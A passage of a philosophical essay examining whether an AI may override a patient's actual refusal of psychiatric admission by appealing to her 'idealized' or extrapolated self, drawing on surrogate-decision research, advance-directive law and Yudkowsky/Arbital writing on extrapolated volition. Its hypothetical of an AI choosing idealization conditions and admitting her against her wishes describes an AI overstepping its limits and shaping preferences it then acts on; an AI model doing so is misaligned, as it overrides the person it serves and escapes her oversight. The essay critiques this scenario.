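Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, suggests another way to keep the adviser close to the real person. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an adviser to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would have the adviser predict what future experiences would be like and judge them by his current values. This is a good answer to the objection that the adviser is a stranger, but it creates a problem for supporters. The ancient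 Greeks needed an adviser who could outgrow their current values. An adviser who judged by the refusing patient's current values would have to keep her concern about her colleagues, unless she already disowns it.

Sarch (2010) challenges a premise behind Rosati's objection, that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He argues that none of Rosati's arguments for this premise succeeds. If he is right, the adviser might correctly identify things that are good for the patient even though she could never care about them. A doctor who wanted to benefit her could use that information, but it wouldn't make the adviser's wishes the patient's own.

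### What connects her to each self

In the signed case, the patient's memories and habits developed from those of the woman who signed. She has the same body and the same friends, and she put the contract in her file.

Her idealized self shares this past, since the AI starts from the real patient. After that, only a description connects them. The idealized self is the woman who would result if the patient thought through every episode and had better self-control. The patient's records caused the AI's model of her, much as a sitter causes her portrait, but the idealized self has never done anything that could affect the patient.

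Supporters can appeal to a distinction that crazy88 and the co-author draw. An *idealized* agent is a version of someone with certain ideal features, however we arrive at it. An *extrapolated* agent, the kind Yudkowsky's proposal uses, is what she would be like if she went through certain changes. If the patient really spent a year thinking about her illness, almost everyone would agree that she was the same person afterward. So the AI can say that it is describing her as she might become.

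The idealized self is the same person as the patient, but that doesn't establish much. A man who once thought of training as a pilot is the same person as the pilot he might have become, but he still isn't allowed to fly an airliner. The patient might also have become a recluse or joined a cult, and she would still have been the same person.

How much the missing history matters depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The table compares three theories with the view that only shared values count. Dowie describes the second theory, which is Eric Olson's.

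| What makes someone the same person | The signer and the patient | The patient and her idealized self |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity (Parfit) | Same person, unless illness breaks the chain | The changes that would link them never happen |
| Being the same living organism (Olson) | Same person as long as she is alive | The idealized self has no body |
| A place among other people and institutions (Schechtman) | Same person, even with dementia | Nobody has ever dealt with the idealized self |
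| Having similar values | Depends how much she has changed | Possibly closer than the signer |

The difference matters on the three theories because each relies on something that has actually happened. It matters much less if only shared values count, so the last row is the best option for supporters. But similar values don't normally give one person authority over another. A woman's twin sister may share all her values and think more clearly than she does, but the twin still can't sign the woman's consent form unless someone has authorized her to.

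Parfit's view that identity isn't what really matters doesn't seem to help supporters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* retells one of his cases, in which a surgeon transplants half of a woman's brain into each of her two sisters. Both sisters are then psychologically continuous with her, but they can't both be her, since they are two people. Parfit concluded that we should care about continuity, not identity. But the sisters have her memories because they have parts of her brain, and an idealized self whom nobody has created doesn't have even this connection to the patient.

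### If identity over time is doubtful

The argument from precedent starts from the claim that we rightly follow directives. A critic who accepts Dresser's argument, and rejects directives because the signer was a different person from the patient, has given up that claim. The critic might say that the idealized self isn't the patient either, so we may as well follow the wiser of the two, but this needs a reason other than precedent. Dowie and Jecker may be able to defend directives against Dresser's doubt, but they rely on agreements and relationships that an idealized self doesn't have.

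The doubt applies more strongly to the idealized self. If a few years of illness can turn a patient into someone new, the fifty extra years of growing up that Yudkowsky imagines for Fred presumably can too. In Arbital's version, idealized people would know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does, which is a bigger change than most illnesses cause.

A sceptic about identity over time can still accept the lemonade example, because telling your friend that there is no orange juice doesn't make her a different person. But the sceptic can't consistently dismiss what the patient signed last year as a stranger's decision and then defer to an idealized version of the patient who has had fifty more years to think.

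## Who decides what the idealized self is like

Someone has to choose the idealization conditions, whether or not the idealized self counts as the same person as the patient. The patient hasn't chosen them, and different choices can produce idealized selves who disagree. Surrogates already face a small version of this problem when they make a substituted judgment.

### What "if competent" leaves open

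Broström, Johansson and Nielsen argue in *What the patient would have decided* (2007) that telling a surrogate to decide as the patient would have done "if competent" gives little or no guidance. The instruction doesn't specify how competent the surrogate should imagine the patient to be, or what to assume about her outlook and circumstances.

Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, describes several ways to fill the gap. If we invent a few more details about the patient in the unsigned case, they lead to different decisions:

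- The surrogate could ask what she would have decided the last time she was competent. That was two weeks ago, when she had just started a new job and wouldn't have taken a day off for anything.
- The surrogate could imagine her at the height of her powers. Three years ago she was sleeping well and planning ahead, and she would have gone into hospital.
- The surrogate could ask what she would characteristically do. She usually puts off seeing doctors until a friend insists.
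- The surrogate could imagine her deciding under favourable conditions, and would then have to settle what those are.

Broström thinks the choice between the patient's usual habits and her best decisions probably depends on why we use substituted judgment. Her usual habits seem relevant if we use it to honour who she was, but her best decisions are probably a better guide if we use it to protect her interests.

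Logic won't settle what the idealized self is like, because a surrogate can know exactly what each imagined version of a patient would decide and still not know which one to follow. Some critics have complained that if a stroke patient were competent, she wouldn't have had the stroke and would need no treatment. Philosophers have tried to fix this by specifying more carefully which possible world the surrogate should imagine. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, allow that this may work, but they think its supporters haven't properly understood the moral reasons for substituted judgment.

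Broström himself favours some idealization. He thinks the surrogate should imagine a patient who is fully informed, has thought the matter through, and isn't unduly influenced by other people's opinions. Supporters of the idealized self can welcome this, because it goes further than restoring the patient's capacity. But someone has to decide which influences are undue. The patient in the refusing case, for example, worries about what her colleagues will say, which could be undue influence or a sensible interest in her reputation at work.

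In ordinary medicine, a surrogate can at least look at how the patient behaved when she was competent. But she has never been perfectly informed and reflective, so her past behavior is much weaker evidence about an idealized version of her. Arbital concedes that even terms like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden". It also notes that giving someone more self-control raises the question of which parts of her should control the others.

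### Eight idealized selves

Suppose the AI in the refusing case has to settle three things about the patient's idealized self:

- She either keeps her concern about her colleagues' opinions or loses it.
- She remembers her past episodes vividly, and either does or doesn't remember her past hospital stays just as vividly.
- She either cares more about this year than about later ones, as the real patient does, or cares about every year equally.

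We can score her reasons with invented numbers. Avoiding another episode is worth 5 points to her if she favours this year and 8 if she cares about every year equally, since losing a job could affect her for a long time. A hospital stay counts 2 points against admission, or 6 if she vividly remembers how frightening the earlier ones were. Gossip counts another 4 points against admission if she still cares about it. She accepts admission if the points for it exceed the points against it.

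| Cares about colleagues' opinions? | Remembers hospital vividly? | Cares about every year equally? | Benefit | Cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 5 | 6 | Refuses |
| Yes | No | Yes | 8 | 6 | Accepts |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 10 | Refuses |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 | 10 | Refuses |
| No | No | No | 5 | 2 | Accepts |
| No | No | Yes | 8 | 2 | Accepts |
| No | Yes | No | 5 | 6 | Refuses |
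| No | Yes | Yes | 8 | 6 | Accepts |

Four of these women accept and four refuse. Stipulating that the AI computes correctly doesn't help us decide which of them should count, because it has already correctly worked out what each would choose.

In the original description of the refusing case, the idealized self has thought through every past episode and doesn't care what her colleagues will say. That doesn't settle the question either. If thinking through an episode includes vividly remembering the hospital stay that followed, she accepts only if she also cares about every year equally.

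A vote among the eight would be a tie, but someone who wants a particular answer can get it by excluding some of them for a respectable-sounding reason. If we exclude everyone who favours this year, on the grounds that this is irrational, three of the remaining four accept. If we exclude everyone who doesn't vividly remember the hospital, on the grounds that they are poorly informed, three of the remaining four refuse.

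Each further condition with two settings doubles the number of idealized selves, so ten conditions in total would give 1,024. They might agree more often than these eight do, but we can't assume they will.

### Whether any fact picks out the right one

To choose an idealized self by whether she gives the right answer, we would need to know that answer already, and then she would have nothing to add. On a theory like Railton's, which defines a person's good by what her idealized self would want for her, there is no independent answer to check hers against.

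Full information doesn't single out one idealized self, because all eight women in the table could know the same facts. Supporters might say that it does, and the idea has some appeal because a fully informed self has nothing left to learn. But knowing exactly what her colleagues will say doesn't tell a woman how much to mind. The order in which she learns things could also matter. Suppose she reads two memoirs, one by a woman whose early admission saved her career and one by a woman whose doctors kept her in hospital for months without good reason. Whichever she reads first may colour how she reads the other, even though she ends up knowing what is in both.

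Another possibility is to look at what the real patient wants to be like, as extrapolated volition already does to some extent. If she wishes she cared less about gossip, that would be a reason to remove the concern from her idealized self. But she has probably never formed a wish about how vividly to remember hospital wards. She may also wish on some days that she were tougher and on others that people would accept her as she is. And it isn't obvious that a wish about her concerns should outrank the concerns themselves. If she learned that her wish to care less about gossip would lead an AI to put her in hospital, she might give up the wish.

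Asking the idealized self to choose her own idealization conditions may not settle which ones to use, because any of the eight might approve of the conditions that produced her. The woman who no longer cares about gossip will probably be glad to have lost the worry, while the woman who still cares may think the other has become reckless. Similarly, people who went to strict boarding schools often think it did them good, but that doesn't tell us whether we should send our own children to one.

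Supporters can reply that vagueness is often harmless. Nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald. Likewise, none of the eight women wants to lose her savings, and nearly any idealized self we could reasonably construct would agree. An AI that helped the patient block large purchases during an episode wouldn't need to know which idealized self was the right one, though it would still need her permission.

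This is a good reply when the idealized selves agree. Arbital makes a sensible suggestion for some cases in which they don't. Its example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could work out what this person would ask for after learning that these preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how we explained this, Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose the toppings. By the same reasoning, an AI that finds the patient's idealized selves split four to four should let her decide about the hospital.

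Yudkowsky admits that programmers have to choose the definition of volition from which the extrapolation starts, and that different starting points may lead to different stable results. He doesn't mind, as long as "we end up in a Nice Place to Live." That may be reasonable if we are choosing between several wonderful futures, but the patient has to spend the next two weeks either at home or in hospital, and her idealized selves disagree about which.

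If no fact determines which idealized self is the right one, someone has to choose. The patient could choose after the AI describes all eight to her and explains why they disagree. She might decide to trust the one who vividly remembers the hospital. She would then be using her idealized selves as advisers and making the decision herself.

### The rules about who can write a directive

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, has rules that help keep the patient in charge of what goes into her directive. Only an adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse treatment. She can withdraw it at any time while she has capacity, and needn't do so in writing. If it refuses life-sustaining treatment, it must be in writing, and she normally signs it in front of a witness. If she would rather appoint someone to decide for her, an independent person must certify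 that she understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her into it. The person she appoints can't provide this certificate.

The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023, a model law that US states can adopt, has similar rules. When a patient appoints an agent to make her medical decisions, an adult witness must reasonably believe that she is acting voluntarily and knows what she is doing. The witness can't be the agent or the agent's spouse. If she lives in a nursing home, its staff can't witness the document, and they usually can't be her agent unless they are related to her. In the Netherlands, a judge must approve compulsory care even when the patient has a self-binding directive, so her psychiatrist can't enforce the directive alone.

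Substituted judgment also began with someone other than the beneficiary making the decision. Phillips and Wendler's *Clarifying substituted judgement* traces it to English property cases such as *Ex parte Whitbread* in 1815. The courts could use an incompetent person's money only for his own benefit, so they couldn't give any to relatives in need, even when he would clearly have wanted them to have it. Substituted judgment let the courts take his wishes into account, and a court, rather than the relatives who stood to gain, decided what he would have wanted.

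In the refusing case, one AI does the work of nearly all these people. It chooses the idealization conditions, works out what the idealized woman would accept, and arranges the admission. This is like letting a nursing home manager write a resident's directive, witness it, and carry it out.

The rules about capacity and signing aren't only there to guard against greedy or careless people. Even a devoted daughter with nothing to gain can't make an advance decision on her mother's behalf. Supporters could object that the AI in the example won't inherit anything and computes correctly, but that alone wouldn't exempt it from the rules.

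The AI's owner may also gain from how the idealized self is defined. A hospital with empty beds might prefer an idealized self who cares about every year equally, while an insurer that pays for admissions might prefer one who vividly remembers the ward. Either could choose the setting that suits it, and an auditor who checked only the AI's computation would find nothing wrong.

A patient with a directive can also cancel it. Yudkowsky thinks extrapolated volition can be cancelled too, because the system would replace itself with something else or shut down if our extrapolated volitions didn't want it to act on them. It would also respond in advance to objections we would predictably have later. This does guard against mistakes nobody foresaw. But only the patient's idealized self can cancel this arrangement, and whoever chose the idealization conditions has already influenced what that self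 will want.

### Fixing the procedure beforehand

People could separate these roles by choosing the idealization conditions before the AI computes anything. Arbital compares this with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. They will find it easier to agree on a method before either knows the result. A panel of psychiatrists and former patients could similarly choose one set of conditions for everyone with bipolar disorder, so that nobody could adjust them to get a particular woman into hospital.

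The panel would still have to decide whether to look at the results. Arbital returns to the ancient Greeks, who have now built a machine to extrapolate their volition. If they look at what it plans to do, they may be horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle and overrule it. If they refuse to look, they may miss a serious mistake in the machine and end up with a world full of paperclips. Arbital calls the temptation to overrule the machine a moral hazard, and the Greeks have to weigh it against the safety of checking.

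One compromise is to let a single person look at the result and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers would learn nothing else, so they couldn't keep adjusting the machine until they liked what they saw. Arbital suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky calls this person the Last Judge. He isn't sure whether the plan needs one, because he worries about giving the past a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, he writes, even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea.

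If the panel saw that many idealized patients refused admission, it would be similarly tempted to add conditions until more of them accepted. A judge who could only approve or reject the whole procedure would make this harder.

Moral hazard is a poor reason to ignore the patient's own refusal, because the hospital stay mostly concerns the patient. It would be wrong for the programmers to overrule the machine just because they disliked its answer, but that is because their decision would also affect everyone else's future.

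Fixing the conditions beforehand also doesn't mean that the patient has authorized them. The panel's conditions would be like a standard directive that a hospital prints and treats everyone as having signed. A patient who read and agreed to it would have authorized something, but the patient in the refusing case hasn't done so.

Defining the idealized self more exactly could at least remove the vagueness. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offers what he believes was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find out what to aim for instead of telling it directly. Roughly, the proposal is to adopt whatever values a simulated human would eventually settle on in an environment with enormous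 resources for thinking. Christiano doesn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* presents another precise model. In this model, a woman can question a machine that answers exactly as she would. The woman it imitates also has such a machine, and so on without end. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", and the page describes it as the best precisely specified model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment".

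Both definitions are far more precise than "fully informed and reflective", so we can say exactly what we are choosing between. We still have to choose, because they could give the patient different answers. At each step, the machine in HCH imitates the woman as she is now, so it might well keep her concern about her colleagues. A simulated woman who had been thinking for a thousand years might have forgotten that she ever had colleagues.

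### Following the life the patient endorsed

Phillips and Wendler think surrogates should ask which treatment best promotes the life the patient actually valued, rather than what she would decide if competent. They call this the *endorsed life* interpretation of substituted judgment. What she would have decided is still useful evidence, because people usually make decisions that fit their values. But if she often misunderstood risks, her surrogate doesn't have to repeat that mistake when deciding for her.

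Phillips and Wendler think a surrogate should follow the life the patient wanted to lead, while the philosopher Daniel Brudney proposes that she continue the life the patient actually led. Suppose a man loved his family, but the stress of medical decisions made him angry with them, and he ignored their interests. Afterwards he always apologized and wished his anger didn't get the better of him. If his surrogate continued the life he led, she would ignore his family's interests too. On Phillips and Wendler's view, she should take those interests into account, because that is how he wanted to live.

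Relying on the patient's actual values makes the indeterminacy problem much smaller. The surrogate can look at what the real patient cared about instead of deciding how competent or well informed an imaginary one would be. If he changed his mind while competent, she should ignore the values he gave up. Sometimes several treatments will fit his values equally well. Phillips and Wendler accept this and point out that there is no value in predicting which pair of socks an unconscious patient would have picked. A surrogate may also be relieved to know that there isn't always one correct answer.

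A surrogate still has to judge whether a patient who avoided hospitals valued her independence or was just frightened. The surrogate can look for evidence of this in the patient's life, such as regret about her fear or pride in managing on her own. But nothing in the patient's life shows whether her idealized self should remember the hospital vividly.

The endorsed life approach doesn't support overriding either of the patients who signed nothing. Phillips and Wendler limit it to patients who can't express a view or don't object to the treatment, and the patient in the unsigned case is objecting. They also think we have an important reason to respect a competent adult's decision even if it is unwise or doesn't fit her own values. So in the refusing case, it wouldn't be enough for the AI to show that admission fits the life the patient values.

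### An AI that shapes the preferences it predicts

AI developers already ask their systems to think about what people would want on reflection, though for more modest purposes. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether users who rely on it would endorse that reliance on reflection. One person who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, while another may be trying to learn. Anthropic wrote this test, but Claude has to apply it during a conversation, usually without anyone else checking. Anthropic also asks Claude to interpret unclear parts of the constitution in the way that makes the whole document most coherent.

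This is closer to the lemonade example than to the refusing case. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and a user who disagrees with Claude can say so or stop using it. But Claude already partly combines the roles, since it guesses what someone would endorse and then acts on its guess.

An AI may also influence what a person comes to endorse. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that most work on AI alignment wrongly treats people's preferences as fixed targets for an AI to discover. They describe several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to a person's identity and most general values. All of these can change, and people form them partly through their dealings with other people, tools and media.

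The problem of choosing idealization conditions also arises with the layers. An AI that keeps the patient's deeper layers and corrects the shallower ones has to decide which layer each concern belongs to. One AI might classify her concern about colleagues as a momentary want, while another might classify it as part of her identity.

Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Making a choice can also lead people to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when they were unsure what they wanted, as people who ask an AI for advice often are.

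Most of this evidence comes from psychology and economics, and it doesn't show that an AI has changed a patient's deepest values. Friends and doctors influence our preferences too, and people don't generally think this makes all of them suspect. But a friend who persuades someone to want something usually can't consent to it on her behalf. The AI in the refusing case would use the preferences it had influenced to construct an idealized self, and would then act on that self's answer.

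Kanwal and Tran propose governing how AI systems influence preferences over time. Among other things, they want people's values to develop without manipulation and in ways that people endorse on reflection. That is a better aim than satisfying whatever preferences an AI has helped to create. But "endorse on reflection" still leaves open how long the reflection lasts and what the person is like when it ends, so we can't use it to decide which idealized self to use.

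Suppose an AI has asked the patient every evening for a year what she regrets about her last episode, and has never asked about the hospital. Her messages will mostly be about the job she lost and the money she spent, and she may have come to see her illness mainly in those terms. If the AI constructs her idealized self from those messages, it will probably predict that she would accept admission, and it may be right. If it had spent the year asking about the hospital, it might have been equally right to predict that she would refuse.

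## Whether claims about the idealized self can be checked

All three versions of the hospital example assume that the AI computes correctly. A real patient would want evidence that it does. Researchers have long studied the easier task of guessing what another person would actually choose, and even spouses aren't very good at it.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, pools 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In a typical study, the patient reads descriptions of illnesses and says which treatments she would want, and her surrogate separately predicts her answers. In one scenario, a patient has spent months in a coma on a breathing machine after a stroke, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Across 151 scenarios,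 surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

Surrogates predicted a patient's wishes more accurately when the question concerned her current health. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the review's figures as 79 per cent for current health and 58 per cent for scenarios involving dementia. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about her wishes didn't improve accuracy either.

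Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, ran a randomized trial to test whether a written directive helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. They assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each paired with a surrogate the patient had chosen, to five groups. In one group, surrogates made their predictions without help. In the other four, they first read a directive the patient had filled in, which either covered particular scenarios or described her values. In two of these four groups, surrogates also discussed the directive with the patient.

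Each surrogate then predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses. None of the four approaches significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. But among pairs in which the patient had never completed a directive before, a discussion made people feel that the surrogate understood her better.

In a later trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, a doctor led the conversation. Agreement held steady or rose on all 12 questions in the discussion group, while in the control group it rose on three and fell on six. A good conversation may help a little, but the gains weren't statistically significant.

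People may make these mistakes because they assume their partners are like them. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in romantic relationships about end-of-life decisions. Participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves.

Some of the scores may also be misleading. According to Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, many studies count an unsure surrogate as predicting that the patient would accept treatment, because doctors normally treat unless someone refuses. Suppose ten surrogates say they don't know, and seven of the ten patients want the treatment. This method credits the surrogates with seven correct predictions, although none of them predicted anything. *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussing a patient's wishes seems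 only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, a benefit this method may hide.

In *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment* (2014), Johansson and Broström argue that three objections based on empirical research give us no reason to abandon substituted judgment. More generally, a standard can be correct even if people often fail to meet it. If surrogates guess wrong a third of the time, that is a reason to help them guess better or to look for someone or something more accurate.

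### Predicting from surveys and from a patient's own words

The survey-based preference predictor that Funer and Hempeler attribute to the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler would work like this:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations.
2. A statistical model estimates how these characteristics go together with treatment choices.
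3. When a patient loses capacity, her doctor enters her characteristics and her medical situation.
4. The model estimates how likely she is to want each treatment.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a much cruder version that applied one rule to everybody. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she would refuse. They compared this rule with surrogates' predictions in the same scenarios. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. (Both probably did well because these scenarios were easier than average.)

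The rule can be as accurate as a patient's family without using any information about her as an individual, because most people agree about the easy cases. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If we predicted that everyone would refuse, we would be right about those 75 per cent and wrong about anyone who wanted to be kept alive. A rule can therefore have a good average score even if it is always wrong about people whose wishes are unusual.

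The personalized version is supposed to do better with such people. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues propose starting with an ordinary large language model and collecting text by or about the patient, ideally with her permission. This could include her emails, health records, answers to questionnaires, and choices in games that make her trade one medical outcome against another. Developers would then fine-tune the model, training it further on this text so that its answers reflect her in particular. They could train it on the medical material more often than on her shopping history, so that the medical material counts for more.

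Doctors could then ask the model which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved. When Earp and colleagues made the proposal in 2024, they knew of nobody who had built such a predictor. The closest examples were models that had been trained on the writings of philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and imitated how they argued. But a model that sounds like someone may be unable to predict whether he would want a ventilator.

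Most of the debate about AI predictors of patient preferences took place before anyone had tested one. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, found 16 publications with arguments for or against them. Half were commentaries, and no working system for clinical use existed yet.

Later that year, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first proof of concept, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if her heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. They split the participants into five groups, trained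 each model on four, and tested its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test group.

All three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners, reaching up to 70.6 per cent. Earp and colleagues point out that two sceptics of their proposal, Starke and Jox, helped produce this result. But the study covered only one treatment and didn't use a fine-tuned language model. Its highest accuracy is also close to the 68 per cent that surrogates achieved across many scenarios. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no hospital had adopted a predictor as of October 2025, 18 years after researchers first proposed one.

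Digital twins, AI models meant to imitate a particular person, have had more impressive results outside medicine. Earp and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used interviews to personalize a language model, then had it predict the interviewees' preferences, attitudes and values. They report that it was about 85 per cent accurate, and say this approaches how well people reproduce their own answers two weeks later.

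That figure may be relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, which would make it less impressive than it sounds. If people repeat only 80 per cent of their answers after two weeks, a twin that matches 68 per cent of their answers would score 85 per cent. Either way, the twin does much better than chance. But most survey questions don't ask people to imagine being in a coma, so we can't assume the twin would predict medical decisions equally well.

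Testing a predictor on real patients is harder. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reports that a researcher called Ahmad plans to test models on data from Harborview, an American hospital. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. The long-term aim is for the models to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as surrogates already are.

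### Whether people give the same answer twice

Even a perfect prediction of what a patient wants this month may be wrong next month. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 seriously ill patients about their wishes more than once. In ten of these studies, at least half the patients changed their minds at some point. Their health, mood and understanding of their prognosis all seemed to contribute.

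Earlier reviews were more reassuring. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, one found that most patients' preferences were stable and about 30 per cent changed. Murali and colleagues say the earlier reviews relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies in their own review, the share of patients who changed their preferences was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

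However, Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, so asking more often gives her more chances to count as unstable. Suppose patients' views never change, but each patient has a one in ten chance of giving a stray answer whenever researchers ask again. Then 10 per cent of patients will seem unstable if asked twice, and 47 per cent if asked seven times, the most in any of the studies. Some of the instability is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the headline figure.

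People who have written directives report much steadier views. The largest study here, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), followed 5,726 Dutch people with directives for six years, with a questionnaire every eighteen months. Among those who had recently experienced an important event, such as an illness or a death in the family, about 97 to 98 per cent said their wishes were unchanged or stronger.

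But van Wijmen and colleagues asked these people whether their wishes had changed, instead of asking for the wishes again and comparing the answers. Someone can sincerely say that her wishes have not changed and be wrong. Only about 7 per cent of Dutch people have a directive, and they may have unusually firm opinions. In the larger of the study's two groups, 6 to 10 per cent altered a directive or wrote a new one in each eighteen-month period, though some of them may only have been clarifying their existing wishes.

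Some wishes also seem steadier than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks to rate what mattered to them. Among those who gave enough answers to compare, 86 per cent were consistent about the importance of comfort, but only 61 per cent about the importance of extending life. A directive that describes someone's broad aims may therefore stay accurate for longer than one that specifies whether to use a ventilator. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, most of the research on older people's changing preferences concerns white people living at home in North America or Europe.

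Instability in people's wishes weakens the case for following past choices, since an old directive may no longer match what its writer would want. This matters less if a directive has force because writing it was a choice, but it would still be sensible to ask people to review their directives every few years, especially after they become ill. None of these studies is about Ulysses contracts. The patient in the signed case wrote hers after several episodes, so her wishes may be steadier than those of someone imagining a coma for the first time. We would need to ask people like her repeatedly to find out.

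In three of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes about their care or where they would die. Better-informed wishes may therefore be more stable, which gives supporters of the idealized self some encouragement. But a stable preference isn't necessarily the one a patient would have after ideal reflection, since prejudices can also last for decades.

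### The missing answer

Each of these results depends on comparing a prediction with what a real person said.

| Study | What made the predictions | Accuracy | What the researchers compared them with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* | Relatives and other surrogates | 68% | Patients' answers about imagined illnesses |
| Shalowitz and colleagues | One rule for everybody | 78.5% | Patients' answers about easier imagined illnesses |
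| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Statistical models | Up to 70.6% | Participants' stated wishes about resuscitation |
| Interview study described by Earp and colleagues | A personalized language model | About 85% | Participants' own survey answers |

Even people's own answers about what they would want are an imperfect standard for substituted judgment. While patients lack capacity, researchers can't find out what they would choose if they had it, so researchers ask people beforehand to imagine the situation. Critics say that people are often bad at imagining it. If so, testing a model of someone's future preferences against her own guesses about them risks circularity, as *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out.

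In the unsigned case, the staff can at least ask the patient once she is well whether she would have wanted admission. Her answer is useful evidence, but it won't settle what she would have chosen at the time. Earp and colleagues note that a patient who recovers may not say what she would have said before she fell ill, since the illness may have changed her.

Nobody can interview a patient's idealized self, so we can't measure how often the AI is right about it. In the refusing case, a model that perfectly predicted the real patient would predict that she refuses, but the AI's claim is about her idealized self.

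An AI's good record of predicting the real patient's choices doesn't confirm its claims about her idealized self. Suppose two AIs have each correctly predicted a thousand of her everyday choices, from what she eats to how she votes. One predicts that her idealized self would accept admission, and the other predicts that she would refuse. Their records are identical, so we can't use them to decide between the two. We also can't tell from the records whether both AIs are wrong about how reflection would change her.

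Supporters could reply that we often trust calculations about things nobody has observed, such as how a bridge would behave in a storm worse than any on record. Engineers can make that calculation because they use laws they have tested on many other structures, and they know roughly where those laws stop working. An AI would need similar evidence about how reflection changes people's choices. We shouldn't assume that accuracy carries over from one kind of question to another, since the surrogates' score was 21 percentage points lower on questions about dementia than on questions about patients' current health.

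### Asking the patient again once she knows more

An AI could tell the patient what it thinks her idealized self would want, explain why, and see whether she comes to agree. This works well when her idealized self differs from her only in knowing a simple fact. For example, the friend who asked for orange juice can look in the refrigerator and say she would rather have the lemonade.

When the change is bigger, her agreement is harder to interpret. She may agree because she has thought about it properly, or because the AI argues well and she is tired. Either way, her agreement would give her a good reason to go into hospital, but it wouldn't be much evidence about what careful reflection leads to unless she had thought about it properly.

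The timing of the question also matters. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes what someone would have decided from what she is later glad that somebody decided. The two can differ because the treatment itself may change what she wants. Some choices are self-reinforcing, meaning that people tend to approve of whichever option they got. If the patient would be glad of admission after being admitted, and glad to have stayed at home after staying there, we can't infer from her later approval which she would have chosen. Other choices are self-negating, meaning that she would regret either option.

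The paper discusses Hannah Jones, a seriously ill British girl who refused a heart transplant. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. If an AI had predicted this, someone might have used the prediction to justify operating when she first refused. But the paper suggests she may have been able to change her mind because people had let her say no. If doctors had forced the operation on her, she might have gone on opposing it. And if she had died after refusing, nobody could have asked her at 18 what she thought, so later approval is evidence only about choices that people survive.

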